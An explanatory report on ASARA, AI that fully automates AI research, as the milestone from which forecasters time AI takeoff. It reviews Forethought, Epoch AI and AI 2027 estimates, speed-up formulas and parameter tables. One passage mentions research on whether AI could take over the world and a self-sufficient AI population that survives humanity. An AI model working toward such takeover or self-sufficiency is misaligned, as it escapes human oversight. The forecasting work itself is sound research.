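# ASARA: timing AI takeoff from the full automation of AI research

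## What ASARA is and why forecasters start the clock there

ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", is AI that can do all the research and development needed to make better AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson introduced the name in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, starts its forecasts of AI takeoff when AI reaches this milestone. "Takeoff" can mean either the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it or the speed at which that happens.

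A takeoff forecast is an interval, so forecasters need a starting point. Suppose someone expects two years to pass between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Readers learn little from that figure unless they know which system the forecaster counts as AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Wikipedia's definition is a good deal more demanding, requiring AI that matches or surpasses people across virtually all cognitive tasks. Two forecasters could agree on the date of every future advance and still report different intervals because they use "AGI" for different systems.

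By the start of 2026, people were already disputing whether AGI had arrived. Dean Ball had suggested that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed in January 2026 because the model still could not do some useful mental work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She tries to avoid the term AGI because it "practically begs to be watered down". She prefers to forecast a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, together with the chips, power supply and robots they depend on, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. She studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI that killed everyone before it could sustain itself would destroy itself too.

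Eth and Davidson base their case for ASARA on what happens once AI does AI research, not on objections to the word "AGI". They use that word themselves for the automated researchers in a toy model.

### Why AI research is the critical job

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) traces the idea to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument uses only the machine's ability to design better machines, so a system that could design better AI and do nothing else would set off the same process.

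Eth and Davidson define ASARA by one ability, which is that it can substitute for any remote research and development worker at the companies advancing the state of the art. This is a high bar because the work includes framing research questions, designing and running experiments, and training and testing the new model, though excluding physical labour lowers it. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, Davidson similarly described AI doing everything that DeepMind and OpenAI staff could do from a computer, excluding the physical work of stacking chips in the data centre. David Owen and Lynette Bye at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, judged that no AI could yet automate AI research as of October 2026.

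AI progress comes from computing power and software. Computing power grows when developers spend more on chips or when chips deliver more computation per dollar. Software covers everything else, including a model's architecture, training algorithm, data, fine-tuning, and the "scaffolding" that lets it use tools or work with other models. Eth and Davidson describe GPT-3 as basically GPT-2 with more computing power, whereas ChatGPT was a software advance, because OpenAI made it by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold a helpful conversation. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion have usually argued that hardware would limit it, because nobody can build chip factories in a few weeks. Eth and Davidson respond by asking what would happen if the stock of chips never grew, though they don't expect that to be the case. If AI progress still accelerated because AI was improving AI software, they would call it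 a software intelligence explosion.

Forecasters start the clock at full automation because human researchers limit the pace of progress until then. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) observe that while humans do almost all the mental work of improving AI, a better model adds little to the effort that goes into the next one. Partial automation helps, but only up to a limit, which Davidson sketched in the 2023 interview. When AI takes over half of the research tasks, people can put twice the effort into the other half; when it takes over nine tenths, they can concentrate on the last tenth, and progress might, naively, run ten times as fast. In general, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of tasks that AI performs. Once *f* reaches one, human effort no longer limits progress. Better AI then provides both better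 researchers and more of them, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies.

The workforce could also be very large from the start. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that this would yield hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model, and many millions within a few years. But the first ASARA might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The condition that AI "can do all the work" doesn't specify how much work gets done, so Forethought had to add its own figure to its forecasting model (AI as useful as 30 copies of each researcher, thinking 30 times as fast).

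Even a closed loop does not necessarily produce an explosion. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so that the same hardware can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, progress keeps slowing. The second doubling needs six papers and takes two researchers three months, and the third needs eighteen and takes four researchers four and a half months. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, progress keeps speeding up. The second doubling takes a month and a half, the third takes less, and the model's software efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start, although physical limits would stop a real process well short of that. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only when the workforce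 grows faster than the number of papers each doubling requires.

### The 2023 milestones

Davidson's earlier takeoff model, published in 2023 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" meant that organisations would find the switch profitable and could complete it within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. He used a fixed year because a task becomes cheap once a machine does it, so current prices would make AI's share of the economy look small just when AI had taken over most of the work.

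Davidson then forecast the time between the two systems by estimating how much more "effective compute" developers would need to train the second system, and how quickly effective compute would grow. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. His best guess was that the second system would need 10,000 times as much as the first, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. He estimated the growth by simulating rising investment and growing automation. With all the uncertainties included, the median time from 20% to 100% was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years.

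Davidson called the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary". A single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. The bigger problem with any percentage is that the speed of AI progress depends on *which* tasks AI can do, as Davidson said in the interview. If the first 20% happened to include all of AI research, he thought developers could be training with 100 times as much effective compute within a few months, and takeoff would be very fast even if the remaining tasks were much harder. There would be no reason to expect this if the 20% consisted of driving and clerical work. In its introduction to the interview, 80,000 Hours summarized his view as being that we might need to train AI for only one job, AI research, which is close to the later convention of starting the clock when AI research is fully automated.

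Starting the clock at ASARA, however, leaves out any acceleration that happens earlier, while AI is doing much of the research but not all of it. Davidson guessed that AI able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks might already do 40% or 50% of the tasks in AI research. The 2023 model covered this earlier period, and Davidson concentrated on it because he thought a fast takeoff was most likely to begin then. He gave less attention to the transition from AGI to superintelligence, which he expected to take under a year.

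### What a fixed start lets one ask

Once the start is fixed, forecasters can break the question of how fast takeoff will be into parts, and Davidson and colleagues distinguish five. Suddenness is how many months or years the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress takes. The initial speed-up is how much faster the first stretch of AI-driven progress is than the last stretch of human-driven progress. Acceleration is whether progress keeps getting faster after that, so that each advance the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes less time than the one before. The peak growth rate is the fastest that progress gets, and the plateau is the level at which physical limits stop it.

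A single figure for "AGI to superintelligence" combines the size of the initial jump in the pace of progress with how that pace changes afterwards. One forecaster may expect a jump to ten times the old pace and then a slow decline, another a small jump and then steady acceleration, and both may say "about a year". Different evidence bears on each view. The size of the jump depends on how much a sudden, large increase in researchers helps. Acceleration depends on the returns to research, which economists write as *r*, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

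The start and end of the transition are still somewhat arbitrary. Davidson and colleagues compare how much 1% more AI researchers would speed up progress with how much 1% more human researchers would. They start the transition when the first effect exceeds a tenth of the second and end it at nine tenths, but admit that other cut-offs would work as well. They say the transition could last anywhere from months to decades, and the pace of progress could double or rise a hundredfold during it.

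### Chips

ASARA replaces the research staff of AI companies, but not necessarily the engineers who design chips at NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, or the people who build and run chip factories. Automating either of these other kinds of work could create another feedback loop. In what Davidson and colleagues call the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more capable AI, which then designs even better chips. In the chip production loop, AI-directed robots build factories that produce more chips.

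They expect the software loop to start first and run fastest. Software is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate the data they need to automate them. Chip design is also virtual, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and testing a new design takes physical experiments. Chip production needs advanced robotics, which has progressed slowly. The delays increase in the same order. Training a new leading model takes about three months, making as many new chips as already exist takes perhaps a year, and building a factory takes several years.

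The omission matters most if software alone cannot sustain accelerating progress. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that it can at only about 50%, compared with 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone. These are rough judgements, but they suggest that AI progress could surge at ASARA, slow down, and then accelerate again years later when chip-making is also automated. Forecasters who want to cover that second acceleration need further milestones, because ASARA dates only the start of the first. However, Davidson and colleagues also estimate that software has the most room to improve, with about 13 orders of magnitude of effective compute to gain before it reaches its limits, against 6 for chip technology and 5 for chip production on Earth.

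### The broad-automation objection

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the focus on research is a mistake. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), they attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that, roughly a fifth, to public and private research and development. Capital investment accounts for about half, and much of the remainder comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. American firms and agencies also spend some twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that automating ordinary work would produce the most economic value. They expect AI companies to do this, especially since most of the benefit of research goes to others rather than the firm that pays for it.

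Even if all of this is true, it doesn't count against choosing ASARA as a starting point. Erdil and Barnett are asking where AI's economic value will come from, while a takeoff forecast estimates how fast AI itself will improve. AI research is a tiny part of the economy and could add almost nothing to output while still determining how capable next year's models are. Cotra's remark that one wants "different milestones for different purposes" applies here, since the share of all work that AI can do is the better measure for forecasting wages or growth.

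Two of their other arguments bear on the speed of AI progress. The first is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. They calculate that if the two inputs complement each other as strongly as labour and capital do in American manufacturing, a software-only explosion would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. They concede that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself. The argument concerns the size of the speed-up after ASARA, so ASARA is a convenient reference point for it. But if they are right, full automation of research would matter much less than Forethought supposes, and there would be less reason to start the clock there than at some point in the growth of computing power.

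Erdil and Barnett also argue that broad automation would come before ASARA, or along with it. They point out that a researcher's job takes more than abstract reasoning. It also requires carrying a long project through, coordinating with colleagues and handling many kinds of information, and AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs as well. Their worked example is weak support for this claim about AI research. It lists the tasks of medical scientists, several of which involve toxic materials, tissue samples or laboratory instruments, and ASARA needs none of those skills. In 2023, Davidson gave reasons for expecting AI research to be automated early: AI researchers understand their own workflow, they can use a new tool without first finding customers, much of the work consists of text and code, and doubling the productivity of an engineer who earns $500,000 a year is lucrative.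 Still, the point about long projects applies to AI research as much as to medicine. If Erdil and Barnett have the order right, ASARA will arrive in an economy that AI has already disrupted, and it will be of little use as an early warning, though it will remain a sensible point from which to time what AI does next.

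## Choosing how capable the starting system is

A company could automate all of its AI research by replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system, or with a million far better ones. The first change would barely increase the amount of research the company did, while the second would increase it enormously. This is why Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, call ASARA "a vague term". To simulate the progress of AI software after ASARA arrives, they needed a definite amount of research labour to start from. They chose 30 AI copies for every researcher, each as capable as the person it replaces but thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies the cognitive labour going into research by 900.

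Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) had already put this scenario to five AI researchers in March 2024. They asked the researchers to imagine 30 copies of everyone at their company, able to do anything an employee could do with a computer and the internet, but 30 times faster. In the interview scenario, computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, whereas Davidson and Houlden hold it constant.

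Real AI will differ from sped-up copies of existing staff. One interviewee thought it would probably be much better than people at some parts of the job and worse at others. Davidson and Houlden allow for this in a footnote that defines ASARA as AI that affects the pace of progress as much as the 30-by-30 workforce would. A system with uneven abilities can therefore qualify. But nobody can check whether a system qualifies by counting copies, because the comparison is with a workforce that has never existed, and estimates of what that workforce would achieve vary widely.

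The number 900 has some basis in the computing power that companies are likely to own. Davidson and Houlden suppose that a company runs its AI on 10²¹ operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵. If AI does as much as a human expert with the same amount of computation, the company can run the equivalent of a million people. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that is roughly 30 copies of each, working at 30 times the speed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reach a similar ratio, estimating that one leading developer's current computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs. Both calculations assume that expert-level AI will need fairly little computing power to run, which may not be true of the first system to master every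 research task.

### Weak and strong definitions

Davidson and Houlden describe a range of definitions of ASARA, from a weak one in which it multiplies research labour by 10 to a strong one in which the multiplier is 100,000. AI will pass through all of these levels as it improves, so any starting point is partly arbitrary.

If the definition requires little capability, the forecast begins early and shows an explosion that starts slowly and accelerates over several years. Companies would also be buying more chips during those years, which would speed things up further. Davidson and Houlden's simulation leaves this out, so its forecast would be too slow. If the definition requires a very capable system, companies could build one only after a great deal of rapid software progress, and much of the explosion would be over before the forecast began. The 30-by-30 figure is a compromise between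 these two errors.

The case against a weak definition assumes fixed computing power, so it is weaker for forecasters whose models let computing power grow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a threshold near the weak end in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call AI research "automatable" once AI can at least match human researchers' improvements at equal cost, even if companies still employ the humans. This threshold suits their purpose because they are looking for the conditions under which AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, and they do not need a date from which to time a takeoff.

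### From more labour to faster progress

Multiplying research labour by 900 speeds up research by a factor of less than 900, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and people working at the same time duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. Davidson and Houlden represent each limit with one parameter.

The first parameter is the labour share, α, which they set at 0.5, crediting half of software progress to cognitive labour and half to computing power for experiments. With computing power fixed, the pace of progress is proportional to labour raised to the power α, so doubling labour makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. The second parameter is the penalty for parallel work, λ, which they set at 0.6, so thirty researchers working side by side count as 30^0.6, or about eight, times the labour of one. The penalty does not apply to thinking speed,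 because a faster researcher finishes each step sooner without dividing the work.

For *n* copies of each researcher, each thinking *s* times as fast as a person, the formula is therefore:

speed-up = *n*^(αλ) × *s*^α = *n*^0.3 × *s*^0.5

Thirty copies multiply the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or about 2.8, and thirty times the speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together they make software progress about 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden work out only this case. The other three rows below apply their formula to other definitions, which give very different results, and are not their estimates.

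| Copies of each researcher | Thinking speed | Increase in labour | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Human speed | 10 times | 2 times |
| 900 | Human speed | 900 times | 8 times |
| 30 | 30 times human speed | 900 times | 15 times |
| 1,000 | 100 times human speed | 100,000 times | 79 times |

Two forecasters who agreed about everything else could thus differ by a factor of 40 if one chose the weakest definition and the other the strongest. Specifying the quantity of labour isn't enough either, because it doesn't alone determine how much progress speeds up. Nine hundred copies at human speed supply as much labour as the 30-by-30 workforce, but speed progress up only about half as much.

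Neither parameter is well established. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the value of λ. For the labour share, α, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. With this kind of formula, a company that divides its budget efficiently spends on each input in proportion to its exponent, so the estimate suggests an α closer to one third than one half. The 30-by-30 speed-up would then fall from 15 to about 6. This evidence is indirect, because the cost of training models is not the same as all research spending. Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that anyone knows what the right formula looks like, because it depends on how much extra intelligence helps research and on how AI differs from human researchers.

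The formula also puts no limit on how much additional labour can speed up a company's research, however few chips the company has. Erdil and Barnett's argument about experiments implies a limit, beyond which more researchers would only wait for the same chips. If that limit were low, weak and strong definitions would give similar speed-ups, and the choice between them would matter much less than the table suggests.

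### What the interviewees expected

The five interviewees were all current or former employees of leading AI companies. Forethought summarizes their estimates of the overall pace of AI progress as between 2 and 20 times the recent pace. The most cautious expected three years of progress to take two, and the boldest expected 60 years of progress to take three. Davidson and Houlden calculate a geometric mean of 5, an average that gives less weight to one very large answer. They double this to 10 for software progress because they attribute only half of recent AI progress to software.

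Most interviewees named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power, so more researchers would not help enormously. Others thought abundant labour could get more out of the same chips by catching subtle bugs, stopping failed experiments early and testing ideas at a smaller scale.

When the interviewers asked about these gains one at a time, the answers implied a larger total. Davidson and Houlden put the geometric mean at 14, or 28 for software alone. This figure deserves less weight than the 10 because most of the separate answers concerned only the experimental part of a project, so multiplying them does not give the speed-up for research as a whole. The answers also varied greatly. One researcher's four factors multiply to at least 400, while another's multiply to about 1.5, which is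 less than the threefold speed-up the second researcher gave when asked directly.

Even the direct answers don't measure an initial speed-up, because they are averages over long periods. One interviewee thought that three years of progress would take less than four months, but that ten years would take three or four years. That is a tenfold speed-up at first and only about a threefold one over the longer period. All five interviewees came from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

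### AI 2027's milestones

Davidson and Houlden take three more estimates from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the research behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* divides the route to superintelligence into milestones. The first is a "superhuman coder", which does the coding involved in AI research as well as a company's best coder. The second is a "superhuman AI researcher", which does all of the research job as well as the best human researcher. In both cases, the company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and the agents complete tasks 30 times as fast as the best human. The third milestone is AI that is vastly better than any human at AI research, and the fourth is AI that is vastly better than any human at every cognitive task.

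Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the superhuman coder would make software progress 5 times as fast. They reached this figure by guessing the size of several gains, such as concentrating chips on the most important project and wasting fewer experiments, and multiplying them. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher. Davidson and Houlden list that number among their evidence, but Kokotajlo and Lifland thought it "feels too high" and adopted 25 instead.

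One of the steps towards that 25 matches the 30-by-30 definition exactly and gives a speed-up of 21. If everyone at a company works 30 times as fast, each person has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. To estimate how much this would slow them down, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast work would go with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60% of the current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, reasoning that research at leading companies depends more on computing power, and extrapolated to about 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is roughly 7, and they guessed that 30 times as many researchers would triple that to 21. If they had kept the poll's median, the result would have been about twice as high.

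Davidson and Houlden are inconsistent about where ASARA belongs on this scale. They say it is probably closer to the superhuman coder than to the superhuman researcher, but in their summary of the estimates they label the coder "less capable than ASARA". The label fits the definitions better. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that human scientists would usually still direct the superhuman coders, so the coder does not fully automate research. The superhuman researcher does, but it is more capable than ASARA because every copy matches the best person at the company, while ASARA's copies are only as good, on average, as the staff they replace. On this reading, ASARA falls between the two, and its speed-up should be between 5 and 25.

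The comparison applies only to the April 2025 version of the forecast. In December 2025, AI Futures, which also published AI 2027, released a new model with an "Automated Coder" milestone, the full automation of coding (AI Futures, 2025). The group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that milestone.

### Settling on a range

Davidson and Houlden's remaining evidence is a thought experiment that doesn't produce a numerical estimate. They ask how much slower progress would be if leading companies had 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. Anyone who expects a drastic slowdown has some reason to expect ASARA to bring a large speed-up. Chan and colleagues make the same argument with researchers who are ten times fewer or slower, and think progress would probably slow dramatically. The argument is suggestive, but losing researchers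 differs from gaining them because a company that lost most of its researchers would leave chips idle, while one that gained millions would still have the same number of chips.

From this, Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8 and every doubling within the range equally likely. The median is lower than all their numerical estimates except the 5 for the superhuman coder. They chose a cautious figure because weaker AI systems will speed up research before ASARA arrives and make many of the easier discoveries first.

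Because these earlier systems may already have sped up research, ASARA's arrival may add less than its full speed-up, which Davidson and Houlden measure against the pace of progress between 2020 and 2024. They suggest that if ASARA could make research 30 times as fast, its predecessors might already have made it 10 times as fast, so ASARA's arrival would only triple the pace. According to figures from Anthropic that Chan and colleagues cite, AI was already completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision by August 2026, up from 1% in March.

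Other forecasters have been more sceptical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether six years of AI progress, the amount made between 2018 and 2024, could soon happen in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records, gave it 8%. Estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Davidson and Houlden estimate that tripling overall progress through software alone requires software progress about six times as fast as before, and their range implies a roughly 60% chance that ASARA would reach that pace immediately. The 18% and 60% figures are compatible, since AI that excels at month-long projects may still leave important work to people. But given the gap between them, a starting value of 8 seems cautious only compared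 with the estimates that Davidson and Houlden collected.

### A broader use of the name

Other researchers have since used "ASARA" for much weaker systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They told participants that ASARA meant AI able to "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They quote Eth's stricter definition, under which AI can substitute for any remote research worker, but say they broadened it to avoid leading participants towards a particular scenario.

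That was a reasonable choice for interviews about people's expectations, which did differ. One participant described a coding assistant that would make them five times as fast. Another expected the supply of labour to increase gradually, with no sharp threshold. A third thought that once humans became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means".

The same choice makes the results hard to use as evidence about full automation. Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but some may have had powerful assistants in mind. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep ASARA models for internal use. The interviewers had asked about any AI that could "significantly accelerate" AI research, so this does not necessarily mean they predicted that the public would never see the system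 that sets off a takeoff.

ASARA has already happened if it means that AI contributes meaningfully to AI research, but not if it means that AI fully automates that research. By May 2026 AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, which is surely a meaningful contribution, while Epoch AI judged in October that no AI could yet automate AI research. Some of the answers that Field and colleagues collected are relevant to full automation, because they asked separately about an intelligence explosion, which they defined as a process that eventually needs no human intervention. In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive.

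## From the milestone to a takeoff forecast

Davidson and Houlden take an initial speed-up of about 8 and simulate what follows. They hold the stock of chips constant and let only software improve. ASARA does all the research, so research labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software. They also assume that nobody pauses the work to study a new system or check that it is safe.

Davidson and Houlden measure software in units of labour, so an improvement counts as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. By this measure, they estimate that software has recently doubled every three months. Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of eight or nine months for training efficiency alone. Davidson and Houlden's figure is shorter because they also include improvements made after the main training run and count greater capability as worth more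 than extra copies. An eightfold speed-up cuts the three months to about 11 days.

### How one doubling affects the next

As in the earlier toy model, each doubling of software doubles the research workforce but leaves improvements that are harder to find.

The parameter *p* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. It equals the labour share (0.5) multiplied by the penalty for parallel work (0.6), so its median is 0.3, though Davidson and Houlden allow values from 0.15 to 0.6. At the median, doubling the workforce makes progress 2^0.3 times as fast, a gain of 23%. Each doubling of software also makes further research harder, with a median exponent of 0.25, which slows progress by 16%. Together, the two effects make progress about 3.5% faster.

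The returns to research, *r*, are the ratio of the two exponents: 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. The time each doubling takes is therefore:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer. The value of *p* determines how large the change is.

Software can't improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden subtract a fixed amount from *r* after every doubling, chosen so that *r* reaches zero when software reaches its effective limits. After half of those doublings, *r* is half its starting value. They say this assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction", since returns might collapse early or stay high until software is close to its limits.

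### Estimating the returns and the limits

Davidson and Houlden began their estimate of *r* with Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They doubled this to 2.8 because developers can use more efficient training to make more capable AI, and raised it to 4 to include fine-tuning, scaffolding and other improvements made after training. Then they cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever-larger hardware on which to discover new algorithms. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 because they expect people and weaker AI to make the easier discoveries first.

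The median of 1.2 is close to the original figure only because the adjustments nearly tripled that figure and then cut the result by 70%. Several of these adjustments are guesses, so a wide range is appropriate. The range used, 0.4 to 3.6, implies a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

To estimate the limits, Davidson and Houlden compared AI training with human learning. They estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations and assumed that training ASARA would take 10²⁸, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, or 2 to 6 given the uncertainty. They also estimated how far human learning falls short of the best possible. People see little data relative to the size of their brains, spend most of their time on things irrelevant to AI research, and can't copy their knowledge directly to one another. Multiplying factors like these gave a further 4 to 14 orders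 of magnitude, and they lowered the upper figure to 10 because some gains might overlap.

The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat that total as 6 to 16 years of AI progress. Nobody has observed gains on this scale. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 rose a hundredfold in three years and reported no examples of much larger gains over any period.

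### The median case

If every parameter takes its median value, the limits on software are 11 years of overall progress away. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so a year of overall progress equals eight doublings of software, and the limits are 88 doublings away. *r* falls below 1 after a sixth of that distance, or about 15 doublings, which take just under five months. By then software progress has sped up from 8 times its old pace to only about 11 times. Three years of overall progress, or 24 doublings, take about seven months.

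These figures and the table below are not Davidson and Houlden's own. They come from applying the formula one doubling at a time, and they assume that a year of overall progress equals eight doublings. Counting only software's own four doublings a year would put the median limit 44 doublings away. Acceleration would then end after about seven doublings, and 24 doublings would take ten months. But even the most distant limit would be only 64 doublings away, so ten years of overall progress, which takes 80 doublings, would be impossible. Davidson and Houlden's simulation reaches ten years of progress in a substantial minority of runs, so eight doublings a year fits their results better.

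| Returns to research (*r*) at the start | Initial speed-up of 2 | Initial speed-up of 8 | Initial speed-up of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 49 years | 12 years | 3 years |
| 1.2 | 29 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| 2.4 | 13 months | 3 months | Under 1 month |

*Time needed for three years of overall AI progress, with p at 0.3 and the limits 88 doublings away.*

Most of the speed in the median case comes from the initial speed-up. If software had kept improving at eight times its old pace, 24 doublings would have taken nine months, so acceleration saves only about two months. The growing workforce is still essential, because with a fixed workforce the increasing difficulty of research would stretch those nine months to more than ten years. But at the median, its growth does little more than offset that difficulty. The initial speed-up depends on how capable a system must be before the forecaster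 calls it ASARA, so that definition determines much of the median forecast. When *r* is 2.4, progress is still accelerating after 24 doublings, and the feedback accounts for much more of the speed.

### The headline forecast

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each parameter at random from its range. Software improvements alone produced at least three years of overall AI progress within one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years in 18%, which they round to 60% and 20%. The chance of three years of progress in four months was about 40%. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI, because without one, software would have to improve by 30 orders of magnitude.

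For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and about three more separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. To illustrate six years of progress, Davidson and Houlden also use an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a millionfold increase in effective compute might turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million superhuman ones, each thinking four times as fast.

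Their comparison with AI 2027 relies on the same estimate. AI 2027's median forecast puts eight months between the superhuman coder and AI vastly better than any human at AI research. Davidson and Houlden convert that gap into about six years of progress. They guess that the next five months of the scenario contain another four years of progress, making ten years in 13 months, and conclude that their model gives roughly a 20% chance of faster progress than that. They treat the superhuman coder as equivalent to ASARA. If the coder is weaker, some of AI 2027's eight months would pass before ASARA arrives, and the scenario would be less likely under their model than the 20% suggests.

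### Progress before ASARA

Davidson and Houlden lowered both *r* and the initial speed-up in their main simulation because weaker systems will already have made many of the easier discoveries, but they accept that it still overestimates the explosion for this reason. They also ran a variant that starts with today's AI. The boost from AI begins at 10% and grows to the full speed-up over five years, so the easier discoveries are used up within the simulation. The chance of three years of progress in one year rose slightly, to 59%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%.

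The increase from 18% to 32% is not evidence that a gradual run-up makes an explosion more likely, because Davidson and Houlden also changed two other parameters for this variant. They raised the median *r* from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the limits from 11 years to 14, since the simulation starts earlier, when fewer discoveries have been made. But the two changes don't match. If the run-up uses up the three extra years, *r* falls only to about 1.3, so ASARA arrives with better returns than the 1.2 in the main simulation. Davidson and Houlden attribute the more dramatic result to the parameters. The variant does show that a gradual start need not prevent an explosion.

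### Newer estimates of the returns

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realize. Their own central estimates of *r*, which Chan and colleagues used in September 2026, run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes a slowdown in progress.

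These figures measure something different from Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, so they are not an upward revision of it. Chan and colleagues leave out computing power and treat research as depending on labour alone, whereas Davidson and Houlden count labour as only half of the input. The newer figures also don't include adjustments for greater capability, improvements after training or fixed hardware. They should instead be compared with the 1.4 that Davidson and Houlden started from, which matches Chan and colleagues' average across the three areas. The newer work thus supports the starting point but provides little evidence about the later adjustments.

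Chan and colleagues warn that the figures may be too high, because computing power grew rapidly while the data were being collected and may have caused some of the progress. They also give reasons why the true value could be higher, including that the figures omit improvements made after training.

They calculate that if *r* stayed at its average and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Their calculation has no initial jump, so all the acceleration comes from feedback, the reverse of Davidson and Houlden's median case. The difference comes mainly from how much extra labour speeds up progress. Doubling the research workforce multiplies the pace by 2^1.4, or about 2.6, in the averaged estimates, but by about 1.2 with Davidson and Houlden's *p* of 0.3. With the same *r* but a *p* of 0.3, the tenfold increase would take about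 six years. Growth models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers can at most double the pace, so the year and a half looks too short.

### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, object that experiments would become the bottleneck. Their objection applies directly to this simulation, which holds the number of chips fixed. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, also from Epoch AI, rejects a software-only explosion mainly for the same reason, and adds real-world data as another constraint.

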